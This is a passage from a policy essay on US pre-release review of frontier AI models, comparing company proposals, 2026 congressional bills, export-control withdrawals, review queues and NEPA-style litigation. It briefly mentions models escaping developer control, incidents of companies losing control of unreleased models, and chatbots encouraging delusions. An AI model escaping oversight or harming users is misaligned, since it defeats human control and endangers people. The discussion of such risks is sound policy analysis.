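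2. File, wait and proceed. The developer gives the assessment to officials, waits a fixed number of days and may then go ahead. American merger law is similar: companies planning a large merger notify the government and normally wait 30 days, and officials who object must go to court.
3. Government test without a veto. Officials examine the model themselves and report what they find, but the developer decides whether to release it.
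4. Power to block. The developer may release the model unless an official or a judge finds it too dangerous.
5. Licence. The developer may not release any covered model until an authority agrees.

A power to block and a licensing requirement both let the government stop a model it knows to be dangerous. They lead to different outcomes when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for frontier models. A model that officials are unsure about is released if they have to establish the danger to block it, but not if the developer has to satisfy them to get a licence.

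### What the companies have proposed

OpenAI supported licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposes that the government test models without the power to block their release. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which the blueprint calls CAISI, would evaluate what the most capable models can do, how well their safeguards work and what risk remains before public release. It could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. These requirements would begin only when the centre had enough expertise and capacity, and a later version of a model would need a new evaluation only if it crossed a set threshold.

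Khan compares the arrangement to a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its faults) combined with a duty to disclose. Khan thinks this is workable for most risks but not for catastrophes. Bad publicity may not prevent a release that the evaluators warned against, and a lawsuit after an epidemic comes too late to prevent it.

Anthropic published its framework eight days after OpenAI's. Khan compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, because the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) recounts that a spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals.

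The draft is much narrower than a rule requiring a model to pass its tests. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The requirement that the risk be imminent is demanding because a biological attack can take months to prepare, so a model could make one far more likely without making it imminent on the day of release.

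Under the draft, outside evaluators, whom the developer may pay, would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department would have to petition a federal court to stop the model, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

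A court hearing can be quick, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within days. It would also protect a company from officials who wanted to block its model for some other reason. But the Commerce Department would have to prove a technical case from the beginning, perhaps against the only people who had studied the model closely. The draft also bars state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and Calvin thinks the draft would probably make such orders harder to get than they are now. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim is otherwise scathing about the draft but says it has good provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

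Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would add a file-and-wait rule to the power to block. The wait would apply to a company's own research, where a dangerous model might first cause harm, and would not by itself delay a public release.

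### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a long discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock judged it harmful on balance for that reason, but also called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). On July 23 the two representatives and four cosponsors introduced the draft's core as a separate bill (*Congress moves at tech pace*). FAI, a Washington think tank, found the new bill unusually promising.

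The July bill gave the Secretary of Commerce a power to block. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the steps:

- A private "independent verification organization", licensed by the government and hired by the developer, decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It has 72 hours to tell the secretary.
- The secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. This provisional order lapses after 45 days.
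- A final order needs a written finding. It lapses after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
- Every order has to state its reasons and what would end it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, but the restriction ends if officials do not act within the time limits.

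Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters story that Senate negotiators were working on their own draft in September. That draft too would have combined a power to block models with an override of state laws. By early December the leading bills had dropped the override. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two new bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, and find that none of the three would override stronger state laws. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

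The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it. The SAFE AI Act, the only bipartisan bill, comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They published an outline in November, and Beyer's office released the draft text on December 2 in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

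Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Department's testing centre could also regulate development, by limiting how fast a company's models gain capabilities and requiring a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues take this to include the power to ban fully automated AI research. Jacobs describes the emergency authority as targeted at serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That authority would take effect almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect after 18 months.

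Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system, under which advanced models would need approval before release. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

| Proposal, 2026 | Who tests | What could stop a release | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
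| OpenAI's blueprint, June | The Commerce Department's testing centre | Only the developer's own decision | Government test without a veto |
| Anthropic's framework, June | The developer and independent testers | The government, if the model fails | Power to block |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A court, if the department shows imminent danger | Power to block, hard to use |
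| Amodei's plan, November | Outside testers and evaluators inside laboratories | A government order against risky training | Power to block, plus a wait before use in AI research |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | A government order | Power to block |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Government evaluators inside companies | An order by the Secretary of Commerce | Power to block, with binding standards |
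| MONITOR Act, December | Independent verification organisations | Lack of approval | Licence |

The difference over state laws affects how much harm a weak federal rule would do. OpenAI's blueprint would replace the state laws with a federal system. Khan points out that Congress could override the state laws on the day of enactment, while the federal evaluation methods might take years to develop, leaving developers subject to neither in the meantime. A bill that leaves state laws in place avoids this gap, though companies then have to follow several sets of rules.

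### How the government stopped a release without a licensing law

The executive branch was already using one of these powers while Congress debated them. Executive Order 14409, issued at the start of June 2026, provided only for a voluntary review of up to 30 days and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export law restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including some who live in the United States. A company that cannot tell which of its customers are foreign may have to withdraw a product from all of them. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

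Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the administration regularly prevents releases using criteria it has not specified. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect make this practice law.

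One forced withdrawal and one limited launch are a small sample, and a request from the government is not a legal prohibition. Still, a developer that has seen a rival have to withdraw its best products for almost three weeks is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. Whatever the order calls the process, companies need permission if they will not release a model until officials are satisfied.

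The arrangement is as binding as a licence requirement but has few of the usual procedures. A company applying for an ordinary licence can read the standard, knows roughly when to expect an answer, and can appeal a refusal. The federal framework for AI, by contrast, was still unpublished in November. Opponents of licensing can cite the episode as evidence of how officials behave once they can stop a product. Supporters can reply that officials already have this power and that a statute would at least limit it.

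The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have set one such limit by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who feared a catastrophe could not have used export controls to avoid the hearing and the deadline, though they might still have cited another reason, such as ordinary concerns about a foreign military.

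### Whether publication changes anything

Publish-and-proceed rules depend on readers who can act on an assessment, as the county could in the Sandy Butte case. Readers of an AI assessment may have similar powers. If a hospital learns that a model invents drug doses, it can buy a different one, and an insurer can refuse to cover the model's use.

This works poorly for the dangers that dominate the federal proposals. Most people who would die in an epidemic are not the developer's customers, and a customer who wants help with invoices has little reason to pay more for a model that is worse at virology. A developer could publish an alarming result, release the model the same day and lose no sales. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups wrote that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. The groups complained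 that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

However, a company that must publish how often its model helps with a weapon has a reason to reduce that number first. Khan also considers transparency the easiest part of OpenAI's blueprint to implement, since companies already publish safety frameworks and reports that Congress could use as templates. And officials need comparable results before they can write a sensible standard. A legislature that doubts today's tests could reasonably start by requiring publication and add a power to block releases later, though it would be accepting the risk of a catastrophe in the meantime.

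### Capture and political use

Opponents of approval gates often predict that the regulated companies will end up controlling the approval process. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios (December 2026). Large developers can afford lawyers and months of testing more easily than a new competitor can. Khan makes a similar point even about OpenAI's milder proposal, arguing that its audits and evaluations would burden a start-up just as it reached the frontier. The effect on small companies depends largely on which developers and models the law covers. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds would exempt most small companies from outside verification, and all the proposals concentrate on the most capable models.

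The companies can also influence the tests. Few people outside the leading laboratories know how to evaluate a frontier model, so the government's testing centre has to recruit from those laboratories and consult them. Khan warns that whoever defines the measurements largely decides what counts as dangerous, even if the government formally writes the standard. Recusal rules and published methods would reduce the companies' influence but not eliminate it, because the field is small.

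Private evaluators do not solve the problem either. Under Anthropic's October draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Bullock, quoted by Hashim, predicts that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would license them, and the SAFE AI Act would use government staff, who have no fee to lose by reporting a danger. Khan suggests that direct government testing may be simpler while there are only about five frontier developers, because Congress would not have to create a new industry of assessors first.

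A government tester is less likely than a private one to be swayed by the prospect of business, but a president can direct it more easily. Officials could delay the review of a company that had criticised them, or rush a friendly company's. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks Anthropic's draft shows that the company is more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government failing to enforce them against everyone. This fear was understandable after June, but the court procedure that protects Anthropic from an unfair order would also protect a careless developer from a justified one.

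The usual remedy for abuse is to require officials to give written reasons and defend them before a judge, which takes time. The July FRONTIER Act sensibly allowed the secretary to issue an order first in an emergency and justify it afterwards. Licensing cannot work that way, because the model is held back from the start, whether or not anyone suspects a danger. The length of the delay therefore matters more under licensing than under any other rule.

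### How long a review takes

Environmental review is the usual example of how assessment can cause delay. Impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average, but a few very slow cases raised that figure, and the median was 3.5 years. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010–2024)* (2025) put the median for statements finished in 2024 at about 2.2 years.

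The current limits, which Congress set in 2023, are two years for an impact statement and one year for the shorter environmental assessment. An agency can extend either after consulting the applicant. Under a paid option that Congress added in 2025, an applicant who covers 125 percent of the expected cost should get an impact statement within a year. In April 2025 the Interior Department also announced emergency procedures that allow about 28 days for a statement on an energy project. An agency can evidently choose to be quick, but 28 days leaves little time for fieldwork or for the public to find mistakes.

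Frontier developers release new models much faster than an ordinary NEPA review could assess them. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, GPT-5.1 on November 12 and GPT-5.2 on December 11, and had reached GPT-6.2 by November 2026. A two-year review of GPT-5 that began on its release date would still have had eight months left in December 2026, when most customers had already abandoned the model. This pace is also a problem for the SAFE AI Act, whose 18-month delay is longer than the time between GPT-5 and GPT-6.2.

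Even with a short review of 60 days, OpenAI would have had GPT-5.2 ready before it could release GPT-5.1. It might then have skipped GPT-5.1, giving customers fewer and larger changes. OpenAI worries about this because it favours iterative deployment, in which a company releases systems in stages and learns from their use. Reviewers could avoid much of the problem by examining GPT-5.1 fully and then checking only what was new in GPT-5.2.

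The proposed windows allow different kinds of study. In 30 days, specialists can run automated tests and try to break the safeguards. Sixty days is just long enough for an experiment such as the eight-week study of covert persuasion, but leaves only four days to recruit volunteers and analyse the results. Ninety days would leave time to repeat a surprising test or check the developer's repairs. None of these windows is long enough to measure a model's effect on employment.

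Testing can begin before the developer is ready to sell the model. Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act and Amodei's plan, could test the model during training and internal use, so part of the 60 days would pass while engineers were still preparing the launch. They would have to repeat some tests on the final version, because late training can change a model's behaviour.

### The queue

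The number of reviews open at once depends on how many models arrive and how long each review lasts. Operations researchers express this as Little's law:

L = λ × W

L is the average number of open reviews, λ the number of models that arrive each year, and W the length of a review in years. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, so λ is 20. If each review takes 60 days, L is 20 × 60/365, or about 3.3.

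| Length of each review | Average number open at once |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.6 |
| 60 days | 3.3 |
| 90 days | 4.9 |
| 1 year | 20 |
| 2 years | 40 |

If each review occupies eight specialists full time, 60-day reviews need about 26 people and two-year reviews need 320, more than twice the largest staff the Office of Technology Assessment had in its last decade. An office of 26 specialists is affordable. Khan estimates that the June House draft implied about $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's testing centre, and expects experts and classified computing facilities to be scarcer than ordinary computing power.

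But models do not arrive evenly, so an office staffed for the average number of reviews would regularly miss its deadline. If each developer's timing is independent of the others', an office that can handle five 60-day reviews at once will face six or more about 12 percent of the time, with an average of 3.3. Real releases probably cluster more than this, because companies like to answer a rival's launch with their own.

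A permanent shortage of reviewers is worse than a temporary one. Suppose the office can finish only 15 reviews a year but receives 20 models. The backlog grows by five each year, so after two years a new applicant must wait behind ten models, which take eight months to review. Adding a few reviewers early would prevent this, but if they were added after two years, the office would still have a backlog to clear.

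The figure of 20 also depends on which models the law requires to be reviewed. If reviewers had to examine every significant monthly update from five companies, they would receive 60 models a year and have about ten 60-day reviews open at once. Testing before internal deployment would add more, because companies use many models they never sell. The rule for when a modified model needs a new review may therefore affect the queue as much as the number of days the statute allows for each review.

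### When the reviewer misses the deadline

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model without penalty if the Commerce Department's testing centre failed to finish on time because it lacked staff, hardware or other capacity. Khan objects that the rule would constrain developers least when the centre was busiest. If four companies submitted their models in the same week, some might be released unexamined, and a company expecting a bad result would have a reason to submit then.

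The rule does protect companies from a government that fails to do its job. If developers had needed approval during the 43-day federal shutdown in autumn 2025, and reviewers had been furloughed, no new frontier model could have come out until the shutdown ended. An administration hostile to AI, or to one company, could also block releases by leaving reviewer posts empty.

The United States has tried both defaults for new chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a manufacturer had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before making a new chemical, and could normally begin if the agency did not act in time. In 2016 Congress required the agency to reach a decision on each chemical first. If the agency misses the deadline, it must refund the manufacturer's fee, but the manufacturer still has to wait. The change stopped unexamined chemicals from reaching the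 market by default, but reviews have since often run well past 90 days.

Under NEPA, an applicant whose review is late can ask a court to set a new deadline, normally no more than 90 days away. This stops the agency from postponing its answer forever, without automatically approving the project. But a frontier model could be out of date by the time the lawsuit and the extra 90 days were over.

Deadlines can also affect the quality of the decision. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that manufacturers later withdrew medicines for safety reasons, or had to add serious warnings, more often when the US Food and Drug Administration had approved them shortly before a deadline than when it had approved them at other times. The agency disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, a reviewer under pressure may meet the deadline by approving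 a product they have not finished examining, and the approval would still count as a success in the statistics.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission. For a 60-day review, this might mean a single 30-day extension, during which the office would have to publish its reason for being late. Time spent waiting for information from the developer should not count, or a company could use up the 60 days by answering questions slowly. The law still needs a default for reviews that are unfinished when the extension ends. It could allow the model's release if the tests completed so far had found nothing alarming, and block it if they had. Reviewers would then have good reason to run the tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks in the first week.

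## Who can sue over an assessment

Opponents of a project often sue the agency that reviewed it under NEPA, and they can sue even if the review finished on time. Most AI laws let only a state's attorney general sue to enforce them, but developers have begun to challenge the laws themselves in court.

### How private lawsuits came to enforce NEPA

NEPA gives an express right to sue only to project sponsors whose review is late. Everyone else relies on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which lets people challenge a federal agency's final action if it harms them. Judges decided early on to enforce NEPA. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a federal appeals court ordered the commission to rewrite its licensing rules for nuclear plants, which let hearing boards ignore environmental reports unless someone objected.

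A plaintiff must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the agency's action caused and that a court could remedy. As the Congressional Research Service explains, damage to someone's enjoyment of a landscape is enough, so a hiking club can sue over logging in a forest its members visit. A grievance that everyone shares is not enough, and purely economic harm does not count under NEPA, so a timber company worried only about competition cannot sue.

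The judge then reads the agency's record and asks whether the agency took a "hard look" at the effects and explained its decision reasonably. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, describes rulings both for and against agencies. One court found that a pipeline safety agency, which had written no impact statement for a rule on liquefied natural gas, had not looked hard enough at public safety. The same court let the Department of Energy treat emissions in foreign countries as too speculative to analyse in detail.

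When a plaintiff wins, the court sends the matter back to the agency for a better review and ordinarily cancels the approval in the meantime. The agency may still reach the same decision. A direct order to stop work is less common, because the plaintiff must also show irreparable harm and persuade the judge that the order would serve the public interest.

### How often agencies are sued, and how often they lose

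Fewer than 1 percent of the federal actions that NEPA covers end up in court, but the risk is much higher for big projects. The Congressional Research Service cites a study by Michael Bennon and David Wilson, who selected large infrastructure projects that had needed a full impact statement and found that 28 percent of them faced lawsuits. A frontier model would probably attract opponents, as a major pipeline does.

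The most cited figures come from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that wants faster permitting. Its 2024 report, *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, examined 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022, or about 39 a year. Agencies won about 80 percent of them. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of a review and the end of the appeal, including the time before anyone sued.

A year later the Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* added trial courts, for a total of more than 1,400 cases. The median project spent one year and seven months in court, and 7 percent spent more than six years. In 26 percent of the rulings, the judge found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to revise its work. Of the 32 appeals court rulings that Danko and colleagues collected for 2025, agencies won 22, partly won six and lost three. The remaining ruling did not decide a NEPA question.

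The Breakthrough Institute concludes that most of these suits obstruct projects without improving them. Law professor Eric Biber disputes this in *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (Legal Planet, 2025). The data leave out cases that ended without a reported ruling, and those cases may have been quicker. They also leave out projects that nobody challenged, some of which may be better because the agency feared a lawsuit. And a low success rate does not show the suits were frivolous, since plaintiffs and agencies may settle the clearest cases.

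The institute's main example is open to a similar objection. In 2013 an environmental group sued over the Smokey Project, a plan to thin about 7,000 acres of forest in California to reduce fire risk. A court halted the work in 2017 because the Forest Service had not examined the habitat of the northern spotted owl closely enough. The court lifted the order in March 2018, after the agency added to its analysis, and the agency won the appeal in 2019. In 2020 a wildfire burned the whole site before the project had properly begun. The suit delayed the project by years, but the court had found a real flaw and lifted its order more than two years before the fire.

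### The threat of a lawsuit, and *Seven County*

Judges may fault an agency for leaving something out but hardly ever for including too much, so cautious agencies add pages. This caution may help them avoid lawsuits, since agencies that spent longer on an impact statement were less likely to face a challenge to it. According to a commentary in Bloomberg Law, delays to the biggest projects are due to lawsuits or agencies' fear of them. The effect of that fear is harder to measure than time in court, because nobody records how many pages an agency writes out of fear.

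The impact statement in *Seven County*, for a railway of about 88 miles in Utah, ran to more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court still cancelled the railway's approval because it found too little in the statement about the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in May 2025. Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration* quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh describing NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock".

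The ruling excuses agencies from studying separate projects and directs judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on what a statement covers and in how much detail. A flaw in the statement no longer justifies cancelling an approval unless there is reason to think the agency might reject the project after a better analysis. Three justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds. Lazarus (2025) fears that the majority's reasoning could help unravel environmental law more broadly.

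Carlton Fields (2025) counted 17 rulings on NEPA claims in the ten weeks after the decision. Challengers won three, or about 18 percent, which is close to their earlier record on appeal. But all 17 challenges relied partly on regulations, and now that the White House has repealed the government-wide ones, later plaintiffs will have fewer binding rules to cite.

*Seven County* would be a poor guide for reviewing an assessment that a developer writes. Judges defer to an agency because it has expertise and answers to elected officials. A developer has the expertise, but it wants to sell the model. It would make more sense for a regulator to check the assessment first, and for judges to defer to the regulator.

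### Who may sue under the AI laws

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) applies only to federal agencies, so nobody can use it to challenge a document that a private company wrote. Legislators therefore have to say who may sue over such a document, and they have nearly always chosen public officials.

| Law or bill | Who may sue over a violation | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act, versions from 2019 to 2025 | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | Court orders, penalties or compensation |
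| AI Civil Rights Act of 2025 | The same officials, and private individuals | Court orders, damages and legal fees |
| Colorado's 2024 law, since replaced | State attorney general | Court orders and civil penalties |
| Colorado's 2026 law | State attorney general | Court orders and up to $20,000 per violation |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

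The two federal bills, neither of which has passed, would require assessments of automated systems that make important decisions about people. Only the AI Civil Rights Act has a private right of action, which lets private individuals sue to enforce it. Under that bill, a rejected job applicant could sue an employer whose hiring software never had the required evaluation.

Colorado's 2026 law dropped the impact assessments that the 2024 law required, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. It also gives companies 60 days to correct a violation. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, this period applies only to penalties and ends in 2030, and the attorney general can ask for a court order immediately.

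California's penalties apply to large developers that fail to publish or file a required document, fail to report a safety incident, make a false statement about catastrophic risk, or break their own safety framework. The attorney general cannot win just by showing that a forecast was wrong, because the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Employees can also sue if the company punishes them for reporting a danger. Their evidence may be essential, since an outsider can rarely tell that a developer left a bad test result out of its report.

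Even where a statute lets private people sue, federal courts may dismiss their cases. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them recover damages, because the agency had not sent the others' reports to anyone. A member of the public who complains that a developer tested its model badly would face the same difficulty, because the small risk from a dangerous model falls on everyone and courts tend to treat a shared risk as a general grievance. The job applicant has a much better case, and state courts can follow looser rules.

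A licensing law could allow private lawsuits without mentioning them. If a federal agency had to approve each model, the approval would be a final agency action, and anyone with standing could challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act unless Congress provided otherwise. A developer's competitors might also be able to sue. Purely economic claims are barred under the National Environmental Policy Act because that law's purpose is environmental, but a licensing law could have a different purpose. If the government could test models but not block their release, its reports would be harder to challenge because they would not decide anyone's legal rights.

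### Suing over a bad document or over an injury

A lawsuit over a poor assessment can succeed even if the model has hurt nobody, and it normally ends with a better assessment or a fine. In a lawsuit over an injury, the plaintiff has to show that the model caused the harm, and can win compensation. The suits against OpenAI over delusions and suicide are injury suits based on general laws such as consumer protection and product liability, and do not depend on any duty to write an assessment.

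Colorado's 2026 law creates no new private right of action, according to the summary of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) as introduced. A person who suffers discrimination can still sue under older civil rights laws. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that in such a suit, the court divides the blame between the company that built the system and the company that used it. The builder is not liable for uses it did not intend, and a contract cannot make someone else pay for a company's own discrimination.

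If a developer's own report warned that its chatbot encouraged delusions and the company released the chatbot unchanged, the report would be strong evidence of carelessness in an injury case. The company's lawyers will foresee this and may want the warning softened. Colorado's 2024 law gave companies an opposing incentive, because courts would presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it had followed the law's requirements, including the assessments. That encourages companies to write assessments, but not necessarily good ones. A better rule might protect a company that found a danger and fixed it, but not one that merely completed the form.

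Compensation works well as a substitute for assessment when one company injures an identifiable person, but an epidemic could cause more damage than any developer could pay for.

### A compulsory assessment as compelled speech

Developers can also sue, and their best argument so far comes from the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. A 2022 California law required online businesses to assess whether their products could harm children, including by exposing them to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content. A business had to plan how to reduce each risk before children used the product, and give its report to the attorney general on request. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued.

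In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary order against this requirement. The federal appeals court reasoned that a company cannot estimate the risk of harmful content without first giving an opinion on what is harmful. In the state's own example, a student researches eating disorders for school and is then shown more material about them. The court said the company would have to decide which of that material was bad for children and act on its opinion, which would make it a censor on the state's behalf. The confidentiality of the reports made no difference, because a company can object to speaking even when only the government will read what it writes.

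The court applied strict scrutiny, under which a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. It thought California could have encouraged voluntary content filters instead. But it said a duty to measure and disclose other kinds of risk "might not create a problem", and it left open whether California could require reports on design features that keep children online longer.

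Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts apply easier tests to laws regulating commercial speech. Under intermediate scrutiny, a law must directly advance a substantial interest without demanding more than necessary. The most lenient test applies to disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and most disclosure laws survive it. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts about a product, not for judgments on contested questions.

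A useful assessment contains both facts, such as a model's score on a virology test, and judgments, such as whether the remaining danger is acceptable. Courts have also treated scientific disagreement as controversy, and struck down a required cancer warning about the weedkiller glyphosate partly because experts disputed the risk. Experts dispute the risk of an AI catastrophe at least as much. SB 53 reduces the problem by letting developers describe their own methods and conclusions. A law that made them assess whether their chatbot's political answers mislead voters would look much more like the one in *NetChoice*. Requirements to assess a few measurable dangers are therefore more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than requirements to produce the broad social forecasts that some scholars want.

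### xAI's two lawsuits

Elon Musk's company xAI has used these arguments to challenge two state laws. One of them, California's AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces his reasoning that the summaries are commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. But he applied intermediate scrutiny, not the most lenient test, and warned that xAI might still win. The case was before the Ninth Circuit in July, when the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) described a brief the institute had filed in support of transparency.

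In April xAI sued Colorado over the 2024 law, which required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems. xAI claims that the law compels speech, regulates business outside Colorado, is too vague and violates equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that companies would have to adjust their systems by race or sex to avoid liability, and objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

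No judge has ruled on any of this. Colorado's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement, and the legislature replaced the law in May. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) names the lawsuit as one cause, along with pressure from industry, though the governor had wanted changes since 2024. The agreed order also covers the replacement law, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). The state cannot act on any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after the ruling. xAI had not made that request by mid-November, and it has until 28 days after the state finishes its rules to do so. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but may go unenforced for some time.

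### Constitutional limits on licensing

A licence raises harder questions than a report because it stops a company from acting until officials agree. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take someone's liberty or property without due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the government. A developer that must withdraw a model already on sale has a stronger claim than one waiting for its first permission. In an emergency, officials may act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as they would have under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. A secret standard is much harder to defend because a company cannot comply with a rule it has not seen.

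If courts treat a model's weights or answers as speech, the limits on pre-release review become stricter. Maryland once required a board's approval before anyone could show a film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that such a board must decide quickly and, if it wants to ban a film, must go to court and prove its case. Anthropic's October draft bill comes close to this procedure by requiring the Commerce Department to petition a judge. In 1999 an appeals panel applied similar reasoning to licences for exporting encryption code, but the full court withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case. The government could reply that it is restricting what software can do, such as help build a weapon, and not the ideas it expresses. That reply is more persuasive for a narrow test of weapons skills than for a licence that depends on the opinions a model expresses.

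### Accountability without long delays

Shorter deadlines for filing suit are a common proposal for reforming NEPA. Plaintiffs generally have six years to sue under the APA, though Congress has cut this to two years for some large infrastructure projects and 150 days for some transport projects. The Breakthrough Institute found that the first challenge typically comes within six months of approval. A shorter limit would therefore spare project developers years of uncertainty but would not shorten most cases. For a frontier model, even six months may be too long, since a successor could replace it by then. Thirty days from publication would be reasonable, with an exception for flaws that the developer concealed.

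Leaving enforcement to officials prevents rivals and determined opponents from using the courts to cause delay, but the law goes unenforced if an attorney general lacks technical staff or does not want to confront a large employer. The Clean Water Act offers a compromise. Private plaintiffs can sue, but only after giving 60 days' notice and only if the government is not already pursuing the violation diligently. Any penalty goes to the Treasury, so nobody sues to collect it. An AI law could apply the same rules to clear failures, such as a missing report, and leave disputes about the quality of the science to officials.

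Fines let a model stay on the market while the case continues, but they have to be large enough to deter violations. California's maximum of $1 million is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, which takes in about $9.6 million a week. If skipping a test let that company launch a week early and raised that week's revenue by more than about 10 percent, the extra revenue would exceed the maximum fine. A daily fine that ran until the company completed the test would remove this advantage.

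A court could combine that fine with an order to redo the assessment by a fixed date, much as judges sometimes send a NEPA review back without cancelling the approval. This would suit a report that said too little about bias or reliability. If the missing test concerned biological weapons, it would not be enough, because a fine cannot undo an attack. Officials should then be able to suspend the model until the developer has run the test, which may take only days.

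## Learning during development and after release

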